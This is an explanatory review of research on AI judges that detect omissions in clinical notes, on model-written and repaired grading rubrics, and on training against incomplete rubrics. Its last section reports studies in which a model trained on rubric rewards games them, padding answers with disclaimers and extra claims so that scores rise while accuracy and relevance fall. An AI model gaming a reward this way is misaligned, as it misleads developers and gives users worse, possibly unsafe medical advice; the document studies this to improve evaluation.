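The study first required clinical notes with known gaps. Two public collections pair transcripts of consultations with notes written by clinicians, and researchers usually treat the clinician's note as the correct answer. An AI auditor compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found at least one clinically important discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most were missing facts. In others, the note presented a guess as a certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion"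 became a definite diagnosis.

The clinicians' notes can't serve as an answer key for omissions, because a judge that correctly reported a fact the clinician had also left out would be marked as raising a false alarm. The notes may still have been good enough for their original purpose, since the auditor was strict and one collection's notes are deliberately terse.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A language model that saw only the transcript wrote a fact sheet, a list of what a complete note should include, with a short quotation to support each fact. Three AI critics then checked whether the transcript supported each fact, whether the fact mattered clinically and whether anything had come from outside the transcript. With the first version of the instructions, the fact sheets were unusable for a third of the recorded British consultations, partly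 because the model turned garbled speech into definite facts. After several corrections, this fell to 7%.

The researchers also tried the method on consultations they had written themselves and already had fact lists for. On the 27 whose new fact sheets passed the critics, the method recovered 646 of 650 facts. It tended to list more facts than the human authors had, so its standard of completeness is stricter than theirs.

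A model then corrected each clinician's note to match the fact sheet. Each pair consists of the corrected note and a copy with one planted error. The benchmark has 500 pairs, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. The main results use 495 of these pairs, including 293 omissions.

Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. AI checkers rejected 44% of attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because a trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also deliberately made pairs that left a trace. Of the 293 omissions, 150 are complete, 86 leave a fragment of the fact and 57 leave a full restatement of it elsewhere in the note.

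Two models also graded how much each missing fact mattered. A fact is critical if leaving it out could plausibly change the patient's care or create a safety risk, supporting if leaving it out only weakens the record, and peripheral if leaving it out has no likely consequence. When models graded facts without written definitions, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the definitions, a different pair of models reached 0.66. The benchmark uses the lower grade where the two models disagreed.

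### Eight simple judges

All eight judges in the main test ran on GPT-5.4 without step-by-step reasoning. Some checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers either asked it once or combined eight answers. The judges' paired AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

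Four of the judges had no instruction to look for missing information, so their poor results on omissions are unsurprising. The table shows the other four.

| Answer | Times asked | Paired AUROC, added or altered content | Paired AUROC, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged (%) | Complete notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
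| Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The last two columns are closer to real use, because a hospital has no complete version of each note to compare it with. The yes-or-no judges flagged many notes with omissions but also almost a third of the complete ones. The scoring judges flagged few notes of either kind.

The choice of model matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked once for a score, flagged 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the complete ones. Its provider doesn't let users turn reasoning off, so it used a little. Its paired AUROC was still much lower for omissions (0.68) than for added or altered content (0.96).

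Most attempts to improve the judges changed how often they flagged notes, but not how well they distinguished complete notes from notes with omissions. Asking eight times instead of once raised the paired AUROC for omissions by only 0.036 on average. Changing the prompt's wording had a small effect. Deleting an instruction not to count omissions as errors didn't help Composo's commercial judge. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without more false alarms, but the judge was already flagging 12% of the complete notes.

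The researchers also tried GEPA, which uses a language model to rewrite a judge's instructions based on the judge's mistakes. One rewrite raised the paired AUROC for omissions from 0.615 to 0.688 on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 new consultations, the rewritten instructions scored 0.626, compared with 0.622 for the original ones.

Letting a judge reason before answering helped more, raising its paired AUROC for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. But it also improved results for added and altered content, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

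### Listing the facts before checking the note

An AI judge asked only whether a clinical note is missing anything has nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues got better results by listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one. *MED-OMIT*, an earlier method for medical summaries, also lists the facts in a conversation and identifies those the summary omits. It rates a fact's importance by its effect on a simulated diagnosis.

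In one test note, the researchers removed the doctor's finding of a positive Murphy's sign, which is pain under the right ribs that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The new pipeline's first model, given only the transcript, lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation, including the Murphy's sign. A second model drops duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest, marking the Murphy's sign critical. A third model receives the note and the list without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.

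The second model then rechecks any fact marked absent, and must quote the note to change the verdict. It can't find a quote for Murphy's sign, so the verdict stands. The pipeline flags any note missing a critical fact, so it flags this one and names the missing finding. The best of the eight simple judges read the same note three times and never flagged it.

Most of the improvement came from giving a separate verdict on each fact. When a simple judge was given the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired AUROC for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

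The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. A note that lacks one of 38 facts still contains 97% of them, so averaging the verdicts can hide the omission. Flagging notes by their average verdict caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate, flagging every note judged to lack a critical fact caught 20.6%.

The other method uses a single model call. In an early trial, GEPA had written instructions that told the judge to list the important facts and then check the note for them. These instructions did badly at first because the judge had no room to reason. When the researchers allowed reasoning, the judge gave almost every complete note 10 out of 10, so they could treat any lower score as a flag. For example, a score of 9 for the missing Murphy's sign would be enough to flag the note.

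| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired AUROC, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the flag contains | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation | A score below 10 |

The cost given for the single call covers one run, but its flag rates come from a majority vote of three runs, which would cost about 14 cents. Individual runs flagged 39% to 41% of the notes with omissions and 6% to 10% of the complete ones.

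Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would correctly flag about 25 notes and wrongly flag 24. The single call would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 56. A doctor could check the pipeline's flags faster because each names a fact to look for, whereas a low score from the single call means rereading the whole note. Adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any fact from it, so the pipeline is poor at detecting invented content and needs to be used with another judge.

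The test may favour the pipeline because the pipeline resembles the process that created the benchmark. Another fact-listing method, with separately written instructions, had a similar paired AUROC of 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts. But this method also checks notes against facts from the transcript. No independent clinicians have confirmed that the benchmark's omissions are failures of documentation. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, although the rules worked reasonably well on further notes.

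### When the fact appears elsewhere

Both methods fail when the note restates the missing fact elsewhere. In one example, a note recorded an important examination finding twice, in the examination section and in the doctor's impression. The pipeline identified the missing fact when the researchers removed both mentions. When they removed only the main one, from the examination section, the impression still cited the finding, and none of the methods flagged the gap.

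The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single call caught four, which is about as often as it flags complete notes. The pipeline missed all 57 because it checks whether the fact is anywhere in the note, and in these cases it is, so "present" is the correct answer.

Such a note may not be deficient, because someone who reads all of it can still find the fact. Without these 57 cases, the pipeline's detection rate would be 31% and the single call's 44%. Fox and colleagues point out that the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, so a doctor who read only the examination section would miss it. They suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

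### Notes from commercial scribes

The researchers also ran their judges on notes that three commercial scribes had written from acted or scripted consultations. An earlier audit by AI models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no faults in another 174.

| Method | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged (%) | Notes with no known fault flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 29.9 | 9.8 |
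| Pipeline | 51.7 | 22.4 |
| Single call | 85.1 | 44.2 |

Detection improved, but false alarms rose about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the single call. The scribes' notes were less complete than the benchmark's. The pipeline counted an average of 2.0 absent facts per scribe note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the audit missed.

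The single call's threshold no longer worked, because only 56% of the notes with no known fault scored 10. A new threshold, which flagged scores below 8, caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions with 5.2% false alarms. The researchers chose it using the same notes, so it might do worse on new ones. They did not adjust the pipeline's rule. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions. In 34 of them, a flag named the omission the audit had found, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

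### How physicians compare

A physician who co-authored the study reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed. Without knowing which system had given which verdict, the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. In six of the ten, including the Murphy's sign case, the pipeline had identified the fact the researchers had removed from the note.

The same physician agreed less with the pipeline's severity grades. Of ten missing facts that the pipeline had graded critical, the physician at first considered only one critical, then six after seeing the reasons for the grades. All ten were at least worth recording, but a hospital that applied the physician's stricter standard would flag fewer facts and probably have a lower detection rate.

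Nobody tested how many of the benchmark's omissions physicians would find. In an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors and did about as well on omissions as on factual errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document found 50% of omissions. These tasks are too different to show whether AI judges match physicians, but the first study suggests that people don't share the judges' particular weakness with omissions.

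### The need for a source document

Listing the facts first works only if a source document contains them. A transcript provides the facts a note should record, except those that never came up during the visit. If the doctor never asks about allergies and the patient doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, the list won't include it, and a note that omits the allergy will pass.

HealthBench's open-ended questions have no such source, so someone still has to decide what a good answer should include.

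## Language models that write and repair rubrics

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but many developers now have a language model write their rubrics. A model can also look for criteria missing from an existing rubric. In both cases, it has to come up with requirements that nobody has written down.

### Model-written and human rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections. Each pair comes with the user's instruction and a record of which answer people preferred. The researchers kept pairs that were likely to mislead a judge. In some, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or had neater formatting or a more confident tone. In others, the instruction implied a requirement without stating it. For example, someone who asks for a walking tour for elderly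 people will expect rest breaks and accessible routes.

Two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only essential criteria on which they agreed. Most finished rubrics had four to six criteria.

Language models then judged each pair without a rubric, with a rubric they had written, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often they chose the answer people had preferred, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

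| Judge | No rubric (%) | Its own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The human rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 points, with a median of 27. The models' criteria seem to have been the problem, because people did badly with them too. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

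Sampling more model-written rubrics per task did not help GPT-4o mini, which scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria, far more than with a full rubric it wrote itself.

The researchers chose some of the pairs because model judges had made mistakes when reasoning about them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. Models released since the study may also write better rubrics.

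The models often took instructions at face value when writing rubrics. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB and "handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and state which cases it covered. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and complete coverage, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would earn in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic of an answer that had assumed 3%.

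The difference was greatest on safety, where refusing was sometimes the right response. Judges chose correctly on 25% to 39% of safety pairs with model-written rubrics and on 89% to 95% with human-written ones. If a rubric lists everything the user asked for, a refusal loses points on every item.

### Counting the missing criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly, using two measures:

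rubric recall = human criteria matched by at least one model criterion ÷ all human criteria

hallucination rate = model criteria that match no human criterion ÷ all model criteria

Suppose the human rubric for the walking tour has four criteria: rest breaks, accessible routes, total distance and a starting point. A model writes five criteria, two of which match the human ones on rest breaks and distance. The other three require opening hours, a map and a friendly tone. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and the hallucination rate is 3/5, or 60%.

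The researchers tested five methods of writing rubrics with a language model. Recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%, and the hallucination rate from 54.1% to 76.2%. CheckEval had the best recall, but it also had an advantage because it builds on broad criteria chosen by people. Its rubrics averaged 14.6 criteria, about ten of which matched nothing in the human rubric.

Some of the criteria counted as hallucinations are reasonable. For example, opening hours would be useful on a walking tour even if neither expert thought of them. The human rubrics were deliberately short, and the reviewer had removed anything the two experts did not agree on. The matching rule was also strict. A criterion matched a human one only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both, so a slightly broader version of a human criterion counted as a hallucination. This strictness also lowers recall. A language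 model did the matching, and it agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

Another measurement by the researchers suggests that many of the unmatched criteria were optional extras rather than mistakes. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It put 17.9% of 732 model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Both figures are far below the hallucination rates. Even harmless extras can affect a score, though, because they dilute the criteria that matter.

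### Diagnosing a faulty rubric

A model could look for faults in an existing rubric instead of writing a new one. Researchers at the data company Snorkel AI made a list of such faults called RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy. They developed it from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. GPT-5.2 proposed categories, and the experts revised them. The version in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* has nine faults.

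| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Gives ten points for a "clear" summary without explaining what counts as clear |
| Ungrounded verification | Requires correct totals for 30 invoices but doesn't supply them |
| Bundled requirements | Has one criterion for being clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | Checks an email's tone and grammar, although the task also set a length and asked for a subject line |
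| Rigidity | Insists on one programming library when others would do |
| Redundancy | Gives separate points for clear writing and clear prose |
| Hackability | Rewards listing ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | Requires academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives five points for the right filename and one for the right recommendation |

To test whether these faults can be told apart, the researchers damaged 60 expert-written rubrics for office work and command-line tasks. They made 480 versions in which one of the first eight faults affected about half the criteria, and another 240 with lighter or heavier damage. They tested miscalibrated weighting separately.

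GPT-5.5 then helped to measure 17 signals of each rubric's quality. For every task, it invented a panel of five experts. The panel for a review of ambulance records included a cardiologist, a paramedic and a documentation auditor. Each simulated expert voted on whether each criterion was essential, which gave a score that educational testers have used since 1975:

content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

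If four of the five call a criterion essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. Other signals count the criteria, detect repetition or compare the rubric's points with the importance of the task's objectives.

A statistical classifier used the changes in these signals to correctly identify the fault in 75.0% of the 480 damaged rubrics, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 read the task and the rubric instead, and was right in 56.7% of cases. It labelled about a third of all the rubrics as misaligned and never identified ungrounded verification. It recognised only 18% of the 60 undamaged rubrics as sound.

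The comparison favours the classifier, which was given the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, but someone checking a new rubric has no undamaged copy to compare it with.

This matters most for missing criteria. When the researchers deleted criteria, the clearest sign was that the rubric was shorter, by 7.3 criteria on average. The remaining criteria looked as good as before. Apart from counts of criteria, the only signal that changed significantly was the match between the rubric's points and the task's objectives, which fell slightly, by the same amount as for rigid and hackable rubrics. The 75.0% figure is therefore weak evidence that the signals could reveal a gap in an ordinary rubric.

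When the researchers moved points from essential criteria to minor ones without changing any text, 16 of the 17 signals also failed to respond. A separate check compared each criterion's weight with the panel's votes. In 10 of the 48 original rubrics that it could score, criteria that the panel thought less essential tended to carry more points. Because the panel was simulated, this shows that GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human experts but doesn't settle who was right. Still, it raises the possibility that some of Claude's false alarms were real faults.

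### Faults in medical rubrics

*Are We Grading Properly?* applied an earlier version of RIFT, which covered eight kinds of fault, to three medical benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged that 97.7% of the 525 rubrics in HealthBench Professional lacked a criterion for something the conversation required. Five models, by majority vote, judged that 89.1% did. These rates are plausible, since the rubrics are short and missed most of Farrow and colleagues' planted errors, but flagging nearly every rubric doesn't help anyone decide which to repair.

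GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B disagreed about whether there were gaps in more than a quarter of the rubrics for 200 MentalHealthBench conversations. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 65.5% of the rubrics and Qwen3.8 27B flagged 60.0%, but 49.0% were flagged by both. Clinicians had not labelled the faults, so there was no way to tell which model was right.

Models apply criteria much more consistently than they assess them. On HealthBench Professional, their average agreement about whether a criterion had a given fault was between 0.08 and 0.30, where 0 is chance. Agreement about whether a response met a criterion was between 0.74 and 0.88.

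The study also tried to repair bundled criteria by splitting them into separate ones. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. A response that mentions one sign gets all 6 points, but it would get only 2 if the criterion were split into three worth 2 points each. Splitting such criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points on the conversations that had them. Splitting criteria that required everything on a list raised scores by 19 points, because responses could earn partial credit.

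The six models tested kept the same ranking after the repair. The repair may not always have been an improvement, since the physician may have wanted only one warning sign.

### Criteria that emerge during grading

Missing criteria are hard to find by reading a rubric, partly because people often don't know what they want until they see an answer without it. Shankar and colleagues, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), observed this when people used language models to help evaluate other models' outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to work out their criteria. One participant could refine a criterion only after grading several outputs.

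The researchers call these changes criteria drift. This drift makes early grades unreliable as a reference, because the grader may have been applying a different standard. Graders can also hide the change. One participant gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't think it was bad.

Seeing outputs can also narrow people's attention. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found criteria drift among both subject experts and lay users, and some themes became less common in their criteria after they saw outputs. Language models also tended to base criteria on the outputs they were shown. The researchers could not tell how much people were discovering real requirements and how much they were reacting to those particular outputs.

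RubricBench's experts wrote their criteria before seeing any answers. This prevented them from tailoring a rubric to one answer, but it also meant they could not learn from mistakes in the answers.

### How Rubricon looks for gaps

*Rubricon*, which the company Handshake AI published in October 2026, has a model write answers for the purpose of exposing missing criteria. The process starts with drafts. GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics for a task, and GPT-5 mini uses each one to grade five sample answers from GPT-5.1 and three from a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Every criterion then gets a score:

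strong–weak edge = share of the stronger model's answers that pass − share of the weaker model's answers that pass

If four of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker ones meet a criterion, the criterion's edge is 80% − 33%, or 47 percentage points. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge. A criterion that every answer fails has an edge of zero, so this step gives no credit for a criterion about something that both models leave out.

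The system then adds criteria in four ways. Gap fill adds any useful criteria from the four rejected drafts that are missing from the chosen one. Prompt coverage splits the task into its explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a comparison of costs, and writes a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't fully check.

The next method, negative probing, tests the rubric for gaps. A model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion, by being vague or shallow wherever the criteria don't rule that out. Another language model call reviews this answer, given the task but not the rubric, and lists specific faults. A final call compares these faults with the rubric and writes new criteria for the relevant faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

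Completeness probing works the same way but starts with a good answer. A model writes the best answer it can while meeting every criterion, and a reviewer without the rubric lists what an expert would expect that the answer lacks. If something important is missing from the answer, it is probably missing from the rubric too.

Chen and colleagues reported the problem of reviewers checking only the points on a rubric. Hiding the rubric makes this less likely but doesn't give the reviewer new knowledge. GPT-5.1 did all the writing and reviewing in the main tests, so a fact it didn't know could be missing from the rubric, the answer and the review.

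In one example, someone in a Nigerian village asks whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is available there or whether a traditional remedy would do. Negative probing added three criteria, including one that requires an answer to distinguish creams sold in pharmacies from injections that need a trained health worker. Completeness probing added two, one for suggesting a specific kind of local provider to try, such as a mission clinic, and one for warning the person not to delay urgent care while looking for lidocaine.

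The instructions are meant to prevent bad additions. A new criterion must not penalise a correct answer for using a different approach. It can require a specific number, name or citation only if the information is in the task, follows from it or is common knowledge. Otherwise, a grader that checks only whether a number is present would reward an invented one. The same rule may also exclude specialist facts such as dose limits, which are among the things medical rubrics most often fail to check.

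Finally, Rubricon prunes the rubric by removing any criterion that the weaker model's answers pass over 10 percentage points more often than the stronger model's, and any that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. It then repeats the adding and pruning steps once.

### What each step contributed

The developers tested the rubrics on four benchmarks that already had expert rubrics, covering professional work, consumer advice and health. For each task, they ranked eight new answers twice, once by their scores on the Rubricon rubric and once by their scores on the expert one. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The table gives averages across the four benchmarks.

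| After this step | Criteria per rubric | Correlation with expert ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Five first drafts (average) | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Choosing a draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |
| Second round | 32.3 | 0.428 |

Nearly all of the first round's improvement came from the two kinds of probing and from pruning. Prompt coverage added less than one criterion per rubric and didn't change the average, which suggests that the drafts already checked most of what the tasks stated. This fits the RubricBench examples, in which the models mostly missed unstated requirements. But the steps ran in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how much each would achieve alone.

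Simply pooling the criteria from all five drafts also raised the correlation, to 0.402, but it produced rubrics with about 103 criteria. The developers also tried comparing answers with a single expert answer, but dropped the idea because the resulting criteria required that expert's particular choices.

The best rival method, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones, had an average correlation of 0.393. Rubricon beat it on all four benchmarks, although one had only 28 tasks, too few for the difference to mean much. On RubricBench, Rubricon matched people's preferences in 59.8% of cases, compared with 59.3% for a coding agent that could choose its own way of writing rubrics, a difference well within the margin of error. Both percentages exclude about half of the comparisons because the two answers had similar scores.

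Rubricon also had some human help. It received experts' step-by-step reasoning on one of the four benchmarks and a human-written answer to each question on HealthBench. The highest correlation, 0.516, was on the benchmark with expert reasoning, so that result is weak evidence of what a model can do unaided.

A small model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 73.9% on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, compared with 70.8% for one trained with the rival method's rubrics.

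### Expert rubrics as the standard

All of these correlations use the expert rubric as the standard, so adding a valid criterion that the experts forgot can lower Rubricon's correlation. The developers doubted some of the expert rubrics. They excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks because of problems such as vague criteria, and they found that HealthBench's human-written answers did not score highly on its rubrics. They recommend that experts always review and improve what Rubricon produces.

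One Rubricon example shows that a rubric can gain a new blind spot even as its correlation with physicians' rankings rises. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe, and asks about over-the-counter medicine. The first draft of the rubric had a correlation of 0.613 with the physicians' ranking. The correlation fell to 0.420 when Rubricon added criteria and rose to 0.925 after pruning.

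Some of the pruning was clearly useful, such as removing an added criterion that penalised an answer for stating plainly that the friend was having anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. But pruning also removed a criterion against telling the user the situation was safe to manage at home, and another against advice that could make things worse, such as encouraging the friend to walk or run.

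The developers explain that all the sample answers had met three of the discarded criteria and that future answers were unlikely to fail them. Dropping such criteria is a reasonable way to shorten a rubric meant to rank good models, but it also removes protection against rare, dangerous mistakes like those Farrow and colleagues planted. For example, an answer that gave all the right emergency instructions but also told the friend to walk around could still get full marks.

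## Training a model against an incomplete rubric

A criterion missing from a rubric hides a model's failure during grading, and can make that failure more common if developers also train the model on its rubric scores. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model's reward rises but the quality its designers wanted does not.

### From a score to a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and a grader decides which criteria each answer meets. A formula then turns those verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it as:

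reward = (points for desired criteria met + points for faults avoided) ÷ all points in the rubric

Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever. The rubric has 5 points for advising urgent medical care, 3 for suggesting regular feeds and 2 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that advises urgent care and avoids aspirin but doesn't mention feeds gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Adding a line that suggests regular feeds raises the reward to 1. If the answer also recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol, the reward is still 1, because no criterion covers doses.

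The training method compares several answers to the same question (16 in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If 15 answers receive a reward of 0.7 and one receives 1, the model becomes more likely to write answers like the last one, including any wrong dose in it.

A quality that the rubric doesn't check gets steadily worse when sacrificing it helps to earn points. For example, a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but also more room for errors and padding. If the unchecked quality had no connection with the criteria, accidental changes in it would roughly cancel out over thousands of questions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) shows mathematically that optimising a partial objective can push the qualities it leaves out to arbitrarily low values. Every gain in score would be a real gain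 if the system could raise its score only in ways that left those qualities unchanged.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured these incentives before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and scored them again. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a change about as large as that from a harmless rewording. An answer could therefore omit the most important advice, add a medical term and receive a higher score.

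### Separating the grader from the rubric

A model can earn undeserved points because the grader makes mistakes or because the rubric has gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used two comparisons to separate these causes. Both comparisons used a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

To measure grader error, the researchers had a panel of three models grade the same answers as the training grader, using the same rubric. Any difference in the verdicts must come from the graders. To look for gaps in the rubric, they had the same panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. If the panel picks the trained model's answers only when it has the rubric, a weak grader can't explain the difference.

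The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Its rubrics came from RubricHub, whose fact-filled rubrics Farrow and colleagues had also tested. The main result comes from training on 12,519 medical questions, with answers graded by GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two graders used in training.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the test questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

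| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers became less accurate and less relevant, and conciseness fell most, as the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

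The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table and told them to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's style. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting, and no doctors compared the two models' answers.

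*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some independent support. In its tests on medical questions, two other judges without a rubric preferred the untrained Qwen3-4B to the trained version in 66% and 94% of pairs. The model's score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. But on science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and the other in only 1%, and on writing tasks, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

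### Criteria for presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers for what they include far more than they penalise them for faults. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria, which require an answer to contain something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria requiring specific facts made up about half of the total weight, and the other presence-based criteria covered things like disclaimers and style. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The remainder fitted neither group.

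This imbalance is hard to avoid because, as with HealthBench's rubrics, nobody can list every possible error in advance. The model's behaviour during training fits the explanation. The share of presence-based weight it satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence-based share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet many of these criteria by adding a standard sentence about consulting a doctor.

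The researchers compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to have come from the answers making more claims.

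This evidence is correlational. Length, style and content changed together during training, and the researchers did not train a second model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the damage disappeared. They found smaller declines on HealthBench, whose criteria are 76.1% presence-based by weight, and consider this consistent with their explanation. But the judges who rated the answers without a rubric never saw HealthBench's criteria, and the model had still trained on RubricHub's, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain why those ratings fell less.

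In later experiments, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Eat Your Precision*) gave absence-based criteria more weight in the reward. The trained model then beat the untrained one in 8.5% of comparisons, up from 3.1% with the ordinary reward. The imbalance in weights is therefore at most a small part of the problem. This result doesn't rule out gaps in the rubric as the cause, because reweighting criteria can't penalize a fault that none of them mentions.

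*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up points. In an ordinary rubric, an answer can make up for missing the most important decision by collecting easier points elsewhere. The researchers grouped related criteria, without rewording them, and gave a group's points only if an answer met every criterion in it. If advising urgent care and suggesting feeds formed one group in the fever example, an answer that suggested feeds without advising urgent care would earn 2/10 instead of 5/10.

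Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's 54.1. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone was not the main cause. Part of the drop evidently came from how the reward combined the criteria. The remaining two-thirds could come from missing criteria or from trade-offs between groups, since the reward still adds the groups together.

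### Grader error and when to stop training

Weaker graders do more damage. The weaker grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts about medical criteria, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B. At regular points in training, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited to the model that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Rejected credit, medicine | Rejected credit, science |
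|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

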